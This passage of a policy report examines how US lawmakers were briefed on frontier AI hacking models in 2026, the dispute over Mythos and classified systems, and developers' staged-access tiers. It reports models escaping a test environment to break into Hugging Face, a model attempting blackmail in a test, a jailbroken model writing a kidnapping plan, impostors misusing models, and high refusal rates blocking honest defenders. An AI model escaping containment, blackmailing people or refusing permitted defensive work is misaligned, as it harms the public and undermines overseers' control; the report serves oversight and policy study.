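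The committee aide also raised the risk of copying, saying the US lead must not become "a temporary lead that adversaries can copy, steal, or rapidly commoditize". Chip controls alone would not prevent rivals from copying a model through distillation, because this takes much less computing than developing the original.

Several questions concerned the government's use of Mythos. Members asked about CISA's reported lack of full access, and whether the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was hindering government use. Garbarino wanted CISA to run Mythos on government networks to look for flaws. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that week that it would be "insane" for US spy agencies not to have early access to advanced models.

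Members also discussed state and local governments and poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure, such as water systems. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that getting advanced AI security tools to them safely must be a national priority. Garbarino explained the concern in June, after private roundtables with industry. Many water and power plants have control systems that were not designed to be digital, so some of their flaws may be impossible to fix. An intruder who gets into those controls could shut down a gas pipeline or change how much chlorine goes into drinking water, which would be worse than stealing data. In June, Anthropic added organisations including power, water and healthcare companies to its access programme, but there is no evidence that the committee's questions prompted this.

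Attendees also mentioned safeguards and secure deployment, but most of the reported questions were about getting Mythos to more American defenders and keeping its abilities from China. There is little sign that members asked whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing such a model. The Commerce Department in effect used that power a month later.

### Which demonstration did Garbarino describe in June?

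At a Punchbowl News event in late June, Garbarino described a demonstration in which Anthropic instructed Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts. The model did so, then fixed the vulnerability. Some outlets presented his account as news of a fresh meeting. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) called the demonstration recent, and The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) described him leaving it visibly shaken.

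Garbarino was almost certainly talking about the 13 May demonstration. The House Homeland Security Committee's account of the event, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), dated 28 June, places Anthropic's demonstration in the previous month. It also calls the session one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos to Congress, as the aide did on 13 May. Correa's story about the bank account dates from the same day.

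Raw Story also wrote that Anthropic had demonstrated a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Punchbowl had attributed the plan only to "one unspecified model", and Garbarino had described getting such a plan from a jailbroken model on 22 April. Raw Story seems to have merged the two meetings. The model's reported response time also rose from under three seconds in Politico's account to 30 seconds in Punchbowl's.

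Neither Garbarino nor Correa said whether the bank was real. It was presumably a mock-up, since emptying real customers' accounts would be a crime. If so, the demonstration was only as impressive as the defenses Anthropic had given the mock-up, which no public account describes.

Garbarino concluded from the demonstration that the government soon needs such models for its own defence. Garbarino praised the president's June order and supported testing, guardrails and a federal law that would override state AI laws, but did not want to slow AI development. The chair was less sure what Congress should do: "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." Garbarino also guessed that 95 percent of members did not understand what was happening in AI, which may explain why the chair wanted as many of them as possible to see the demonstration.

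### The Senate

General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, gave a briefing on Mythos to the Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican chair, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, and its top Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner confirmed this to Politico in May but declined to give details. The date of the briefing is not public. It was probably classified, given Rudd's position, but that has not been confirmed. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that on 11 June Warner attributed to Rudd a claim about what Mythos had done to classified systems.

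Unlike the House committee, Cotton and Warner heard about the model from a government official, Rudd, whose agency had access to it. Rudd had no product to sell, but an intelligence agency has its own interest in keeping early access to such models.

Other senior members were still waiting in mid-May. Gary Peters of Michigan, the top Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, told Politico he was interested in seeing Mythos's hacking abilities. So did Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cyber, and Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chairs House Armed Services. An anonymous source said Anthropic would return to the Capitol that week to brief more lawmakers, but it is not clear who attended.

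### From demonstrations to demands

Ogles's subcommittee held its open hearing on 4 June. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses as Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of the start-up Corridor Security and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had briefed the committee in private, belong to Meserole's forum but sent no witnesses of their own, so they did not answer questions about their models in public that day.

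Members soon wanted briefings from the government as well. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), the four House members who questioned the Commerce Department about its June restrictions offered to hear the answers in a briefing or, if necessary, a classified roundtable.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Companies had chosen what to show Congress in the spring, but now members wanted explanations of the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, were due in Warner's office within days, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

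On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez, who had both missed the May demonstration, sent OpenAI a letter asking for a briefing as soon as possible (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They announced the request on 3 August in the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). In the letter, they asked for an account of the escape and raised the concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. They also pointed out that safeguards against misuse can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an intrusion. It is not clear whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

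A week later, Ramirez helped lead a call for House Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, opened an investigation of OpenAI. Hawley called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report on the incident, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

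Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged another private briefing that month. The scheduled speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. This avoided the problem of companies presenting their own products, but senators were still likely to hear mostly one side because Hinton and Tegmark are well-known advocates of caution.

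By November, members were pressing the White House in public. Rounds and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence to urge a national effort against AI-enabled attacks, which they said were outpacing the country's defences (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

On 2 December the House Oversight Committee held an open hearing on the summer's break-ins, where Democrats made their promise to investigate AI companies. Frost, who had doubted in April that Congress would act, said companies that build models capable of such attacks must also secure the systems they run. Johnson reported that Burlison first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and warned that a rule might take two or three years to write and be out of date when it took effect. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland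 Security Committee is also preparing hearings on AI, in response to an investigation in which the four most-used AI platforms all produced plans for a terrorist attack, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

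## What can a closed briefing establish, and who can check it?

A closed briefing can show lawmakers that a model did something at least once, under conditions the presenter chose. It is much worse at showing how often the model succeeds, how it would do against a well-defended target, or whether a competitor's model could do the same. Most lawmakers can't test such claims themselves, and outside experts don't see what the lawmakers saw.

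### Reasons for privacy

Unpatched flaws are the best reason to close a briefing to the public. When Mythos Preview launched, nearly all the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and demonstrating one in public would have given it to attackers. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as how they build a harness or which customers have weak systems. Intelligence officials may want to tell members which foreign group is using a model without revealing how they found out. Members can also ask basic questions, such as what an exploit is, more comfortably without cameras.

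These reasons justify less secrecy than they seem to. The details of a flaw need to stay secret only for a while. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the details of a flaw it reported on the day of the May demonstration could stay private until 25 September at the latest. Members described the demonstration to reporters within hours, so it probably contained few secrets. If the bank was a mock-up, Anthropic could perhaps have shown most of the demonstration in public.

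### What a demonstration leaves out

The developer chooses the target, the tools and usually the run that members see. In April, Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A company could show a committee a genuine recording of one of those successes, and members could not tell whether the model succeeds 30 percent or 100 percent of the time. An outside expert would ask how many attempts had failed, whether anyone was defending the target and whether a cheaper model could do the same. No public account of the May demonstration mentions such an expert.

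Members may also struggle to use what they learn. After an unclassified briefing they can talk freely, but they have no transcript to cite when a colleague remembers it differently. After a classified briefing, a member who reveals secrets risks punishment by their own chamber, although the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. Each intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full chamber decides.

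A closed hearing solves some of these problems. The committee still excludes the public, but it can put witnesses under oath, and it keeps a transcript that it can edit and publish later. Lying to a committee at a hearing is a crime, but it is less clear whether the same law covers an informal briefing. Committees can also combine closed and open sessions. On 28 April the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) met its witnesses in a classified room and then took their testimony in open session.

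Developers could also make secret findings easier to check. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A company could publish the hash of a vulnerability report on the day of a briefing and the report itself once a patch exists. Anyone could then confirm that the company hadn't changed the report since the briefing, but not how many failed attempts the company left out.

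### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Rudd, the NSA's director, who had briefed him and Senator Cotton on the model that spring.

Warner was arguing for compulsory testing. A blog post, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, has a longer version of the remark, in which Warner was thankful that the model belonged to Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary tests if a "less ethical CEO" had one like it. FedScoop reported that Warner had already told the Treasury Secretary on 3 June that a purely voluntary regime would put banks and national security at risk. So Warner had a reason to use the most alarming version of the story, though that doesn't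 make it false.

The hearing was open and webcast, but nobody there could confirm or correct the claim. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. None represented the NSA or Anthropic. Three days earlier, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, had complained in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the hearing would lack key witnesses from the administration.

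*The Economist* quoted Warner on 14 June, and social media users presented the quote as confirmation from the NSA of a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to read the words literally. Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not adding caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

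On 23 June an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a milder account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Two days later, Pakistan's Express Tribune ran a Reuters story about the Associated Press report under a subheading that still presented the stronger claim as the NSA chief's words.

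A third account appears in a comment on the forum Hacker News, which reproduces what the commenter describes as an update from *The Economist*. In the update, a US official says that Warner misunderstood Rudd, who had used the words "hours, not weeks" about a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. This may be the same official who spoke to the Associated Press, so the two accounts should not be counted as independent.

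The milder version is more likely. Classified networks are generally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably had to give the model access to them, which Warner's sentence left out. The officials' accounts also fit the published tests, in which Mythos found flaws easily but did not always complete an attack. But the official's correction was only that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them within hours. The official did not deny that Mythos eventually broke in. It could still have done so in two days, for example, which would be very serious.

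### What each version would mean for policy

If Warner's words were literally true, and the model did this by itself, the government would have a strong case for controlling who could use it. Theft of its weights would be an emergency. The government would also have to rebuild the defences of its classified networks before another country had a similar model, whatever it decided about Anthropic's model.

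If Mythos only found flaws quickly, the urgent need would be for people to confirm and repair them. Taking the model away from defenders would then do harm, and the case for blocking its release would be weaker, especially if other models could find the same flaws. That month, more than 100 security experts and company leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks".

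Human testers may also have used Mythos to finish in hours what used to take them weeks. In that case, officials would need to measure how much the model helps a skilled team, because a test of the model working alone could badly underestimate the danger.

Warner's argument for compulsory testing holds whichever version of events is right. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the exercise was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, so the government learned of the problem with the developer's cooperation, which another developer might not give. But the argument for a release control depends much more on which version is right.

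To choose between the versions, the public would need to know:

- whether the model started outside the networks or already had access
- whether the testers used live systems or copies
- how much people and other software helped
- how many systems "almost all" referred to
- how long each successful break-in took, if there were any

None of this is public. The Next Web describes a test on the agencies' own classified environments, while Virtual Uncle says the NSA used replicas but gives no source. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) noted on 21 June that there was no incident report, technical bulletin or list of affected systems. The NSA would not have been a neutral judge even if it had commented. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) relays that newspaper's report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to put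 Mythos to use. The NSA may also not want to reveal weaknesses in its networks. If Rudd made the remark in the briefing to Warner and Cotton, Cotton is one of the few people outside the executive branch who could say whether Warner repeated it correctly.

### Other ways to find out

A legislature has several alternatives to a closed briefing, and most of them solve one of its problems while creating another.

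| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | Public record, with witnesses who can disagree | Witnesses may decline to come and can't discuss secrets |
| Written questions | A written answer that anyone can quote | Answers can be late or vague |
| Subpoena | Legal force, including for internal documents | Usually needs the chair's support, and disputes can be slow |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Professional auditors independent of the agency | Slow, with little power over private companies |
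| Whistleblower | Information that leaders might withhold | Depends on someone taking a personal risk |
| Required notification | Officials must inform Congress without being asked | Often secret and limited to a few members |

Open hearings work best when members already have something published to ask about. At a House hearing on competition with China, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about a company paper in which Claude attempted blackmail in a test scenario. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce the risks, and Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better", according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Anyone could read the paper and judge Clark's answer. But a committee can't question people who stay away, and Legis1 reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia turned down Warren's invitation to the June hearing.

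Written questions get officials to commit to a position. Before the Senate confirmed Rudd, Warren asked about chips, and Rudd answered that China was "aggressively seeking to acquire" advanced ones for AI-enhanced weapons, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026). The answer is useful to quote, but it contains little that Warren didn't already believe. A nominee who needs senators' votes also has more reason to answer than a director already in office. Nobody has published a similar written exchange with Rudd about the Mythos exercise, though one would be an obvious way to settle what Rudd meant.

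A committee could instead subpoena the records of the test. Anthropic may hold some of them, but the most important are probably classified and belong to the agencies, which could resist or ask the president to claim executive privilege. The Government Accountability Office can examine federal agencies' records, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. It has no general power to inspect an AI company's models. Its reports often take many months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

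Whistleblowers can reveal what an agency's leaders would rather keep quiet. An intelligence employee takes an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has another seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. But in February 2026 Warner and Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, protested that one complaint had reached Congress more than nine months after it was filed. They also objected that the committees still could not see the intelligence report behind it, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). This procedure covers the intelligence agencies' employees and contractors, so an engineer at an AI company would need a different law.

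If the government published its tests, outsiders could check many claims without any of these procedures. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the natural body to publish them. In June, however, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

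The pause was only partial, because CAISI and the British institute later published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat from California, asked the Commerce Department to explain by 1 September what justified blocking CAISI's model assessment reports. Congress could fix this fairly easily by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each test, with a delay for unpatched flaws.

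### Could Congress require notification?

US law already requires the executive branch to tell Congress about some secret activities. The broadest duty is in the National Security Act, which requires intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant operations they are planning.

Stricter rules apply to covert action, which is government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision. The president must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances,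 the president can limit the report to eight members of Congress, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion" and an explanation of the delay.

A 2018 law classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which generally exempts them from the covert action rules. Instead, the Defense Secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The secretary must also report the use of a cyber weapon within 48 hours and send the committees the combined results of legal reviews of such weapons every quarter.

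These rules would already cover some uses of Mythos. If the NSA used the model in a significant spying operation, the intelligence committees should hear about it. But the rules place duties only on officials, and only for things the government does or plans to do. A private company can train a model with dangerous abilities before any official knows about it. A notification law for such models would therefore need to require the developer to tell an agency, and the agency to tell Congress within a fixed time.

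The June executive order could trigger the second step. Congress could require officials to notify the relevant committees within, say, 48 hours of deciding that a model's cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold, and to describe the evidence. It could require the same for confidential agreements with developers. By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

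Copying the covert action rules exactly would be a mistake, though. The intelligence committees can handle secrets, but the other committees that write the laws on software, banks and hospitals would need at least an unclassified version of the notice. The notified members can cut a spy agency's budget, so they have more leverage over an agency than over a company. Notification also would not improve the evidence. Warner had heard from the head of the NSA personally, and an official still had to correct his account. A written notice stating the conditions of the test would have made such confusion less likely.

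### Who in Congress can judge the evidence?

In 1995, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, its own body for studying new technology. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service explains policy choices to members, but neither tests frontier models. To learn what these models can do, Congress therefore depends on developers and on agencies such as CAISI and the NSA, which it is also supposed to oversee. Secrecy makes this dependence worse because many members' aides lack the clearance to attend the most sensitive briefings.

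Some members have technical training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Ted Lieu of California studied computer science, and Bill Foster of Illinois was a physicist. All three joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest, when it launched on 19 November 2026.

The caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans. At least one member, Himes, also sits on the House Intelligence Committee. None of the four lawmakers who lead the House Homeland Security Committee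 and its cybersecurity subcommittee was on the founding list.

The caucus plans to bring developers, technical experts and government officials together to brief members and staff after a serious AI incident, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). This could improve on the spring briefings if the experts see the evidence beforehand and can contradict the company. The announcement includes no commitment to either and doesn't specify whether the sessions will be open. The caucus can't issue subpoenas, so a company could decline to attend, and House rules don't allow the caucus a separate budget or staff.

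The caucus can still help write laws, and it lets members from other committees take part. On the day it launched, three of its members published an outline for a broad AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The caucus's briefing paper would have benefited from outside review. Smalley quotes its claim that AI tools have "drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations". The evidence for that is mixed, since a capable state-sponsored group carried out the best-documented campaign.

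## How does staged access work, and who chooses the users?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give access to their strongest hacking models in stages, and so far each company has mostly chosen its own users. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April 2026, and access has widened quickly since then. Since October, individual security researchers have been able to apply for a newer Mythos model with a passport and a description of their work.

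### From GPT-2 to differential access

OpenAI tried a staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version and held back the largest one. It published larger versions in May and August, then the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had built and released their own copy, about six months after OpenAI's first announcement.

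OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, one model size at a time, and shared the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security before publishing them. But once it had published a version's weights, it could no longer control how people used that version. In *Structured Access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep the weights private and let people use a model only through a service the developer controls. The developer can then limit what people do with the model and watch for abuse, as Anthropic does with Claude.

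A controlled service also lets a developer give some users more access than others. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the think tank IAPS, applied this idea to hacking and called it differential access. It proposed that developers deliberately favor defenders by offering low-risk tools widely, vetting users of riskier ones, and withholding the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for trusted defenders. Project Glasswing began close to the strictest of these tiers. The approach works only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers and attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

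### How a scheme works

The developer first has to decide that a model needs restricting. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because it was so good at writing exploits. OpenAI rates its models on a written scale and can restrict a model rated below Critical, the top level. It restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Under the June executive order, the NSA director decides whether a model that a developer has volunteered passes the secret threshold, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains.

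Next, the developer chooses the first users. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A few such partners can protect many people, because one company's patch can reach all of its customers.

A developer that takes applications has to check who the applicants are and what they want to do. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide a business registration number. A firm that wants to use the model for authorised attacks must also show evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services,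 two certified testers and a recent client document. Applicants also attest to their own security measures, including background checks for the more permissive tiers, so Anthropic relies partly on their honesty.

The developer then limits what each group can do. Anthropic has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
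| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data. By default, each tier covers only an organisation's own security work, and a firm needs separate approval to use it for clients' work.

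A verified user can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the developer also has to monitor use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers are exempt, which presumably makes misuse harder to investigate.

Finally, the developer can widen access or take it away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a user's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

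### Anthropic's move from invitations to applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 named partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and expected partners to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could.

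When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, which was a reason to hurry. But it also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so a scheme with 200 members could only be a start.

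A week later, Anthropic announced Fable 5 for the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic screened requests to Fable 5 rather than its users, and software diverted some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, so most customers would rarely have noticed. A security team would have noticed much more often, because its everyday work resembles the diverted requests.

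Anthropic set different limits for Opus 5, a later public model. Its safeguards let it look for vulnerabilities in source code but block it from writing exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected these safeguards to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. In the hospital example, Opus 5 could point out the missing ownership check but should refuse to write the script that copies the records. This rule only stops attackers who can't write the exploit themselves, so it gives more protection when the exploit is difficult to write.

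In August, Anthropic began giving more customers the model's results without the model itself. Large customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That is probably right, because a customer can't ask for an exploit. But a detailed description of a flaw in widely used software would still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

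The October tiers replaced this patchwork with one application process, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the programme in November. Its listed price starts at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview once a partner had used up its free credits.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI took applications from the start. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

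In May, OpenAI set up three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Everyone could use the ordinary model. Through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for securing critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the responses at each level to requests about a published flaw. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit. With trusted access, it wrote one for a practice server but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and ran it successfully on a test machine.

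The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. From June, users with the highest level of access also had a model that was better at hacking. The full version turned 39.5 percent of the known flaws in one benchmark into working exploits, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

OpenAI renamed its access levels in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the separate software that blocks cyber requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95 percent. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent for ordinary users and 2 percent for Blue users. Almost all of the increase in completed requests therefore comes with the move from Blue to Red. The test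 provides little evidence about routine defence, where Blue users have more to gain.

Access to the newest model is narrower still. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that those customers came from the Daybreak Red tier and that OpenAI said it would later include the rest of the tier.

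OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes now look fairly similar. Both verify identity, keep the most permissive models for a smaller group and monitor use. But OpenAI opened both of its August tiers to approved individuals, while Anthropic lets only organisations apply for the tiers that allow attacks.

### Who was left out or had to wait?

CISA is the most surprising case. Axios reported that both companies were working in April to get federal agencies access, but in mid-May CISA still reportedly lacked full use of Mythos. Neither company has given a clear public reason. The June order directed CISA to help other federal agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA would find that job harder without good access of its own.

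Small utilities also got access late. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. Its explanation for choosing big software suppliers partly makes sense, since a small water company rarely writes the programs it runs and benefits when the supplier fixes them. But the water company also has its own settings, passwords and old control equipment, which the supplier may never examine.

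Both developers now try to reach small organisations through security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how companies such as Accenture and Cloudflare hold the access and use the model for their customers. A water company then doesn't need to hire someone who can run the model, but it must be able to pay the security firm. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for infrastructure operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to *Daybreak*.

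Glasswing included open-source maintainers from the start through the Linux Foundation, and others could apply separately. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announced $35 million in credits in August. But access may not be what maintainers need most. OpenAI cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of a year's new code. A team that small could easily get more reports of flaws than it can handle. OpenAI therefore pays outside researchers to check findings before they reach the maintainers, which seems more useful than giving every volunteer access.

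All 11 of Glasswing's named launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But ENISA later had to wait for Mythos 5. The delays were not entirely Anthropic's choice. When the US government lifted its export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. OpenAI announced partnerships that month with ENISA and with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

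Early access may also have given CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, an advantage over competitors outside the scheme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent and data. There is no evidence that either developer chose partners to harm a rival, but both sell their models to the companies they vet.

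### How access schemes fail

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor. Vetting the approved organisations does not solve this problem, because contractors and suppliers may also be able to reach the model. Unauthorised access is easier to contain than theft of the weights, because the developer can still shut off an account.

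Approved users could also turn out to be attackers. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 pretended to be doing defensive testing, but it didn't have to pass the checks that Anthropic now applies to its permissive tiers. Those checks should stop casual impostors. A patient, well-funded intelligence service is harder to stop, because it could work through a real company or recruit someone who already has access. Monitoring matters more than identity checks against such a group.

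Schemes also fail when they block honest users. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even inside Daybreak Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced techniques, and researchers complained. Anthropic warns that its approved users may still be wrongly blocked, and says high demand is slowing its reviews for Red Team Access. A defender who waits a month for approval loses much of the head start that the scheme is supposed to provide.

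Access rules also do not stop a model from misbehaving when no user is malicious. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model pursues something its users did not intend. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began in OpenAI's own test environment, so vetting customers would not have prevented it.

### What could a statute add?

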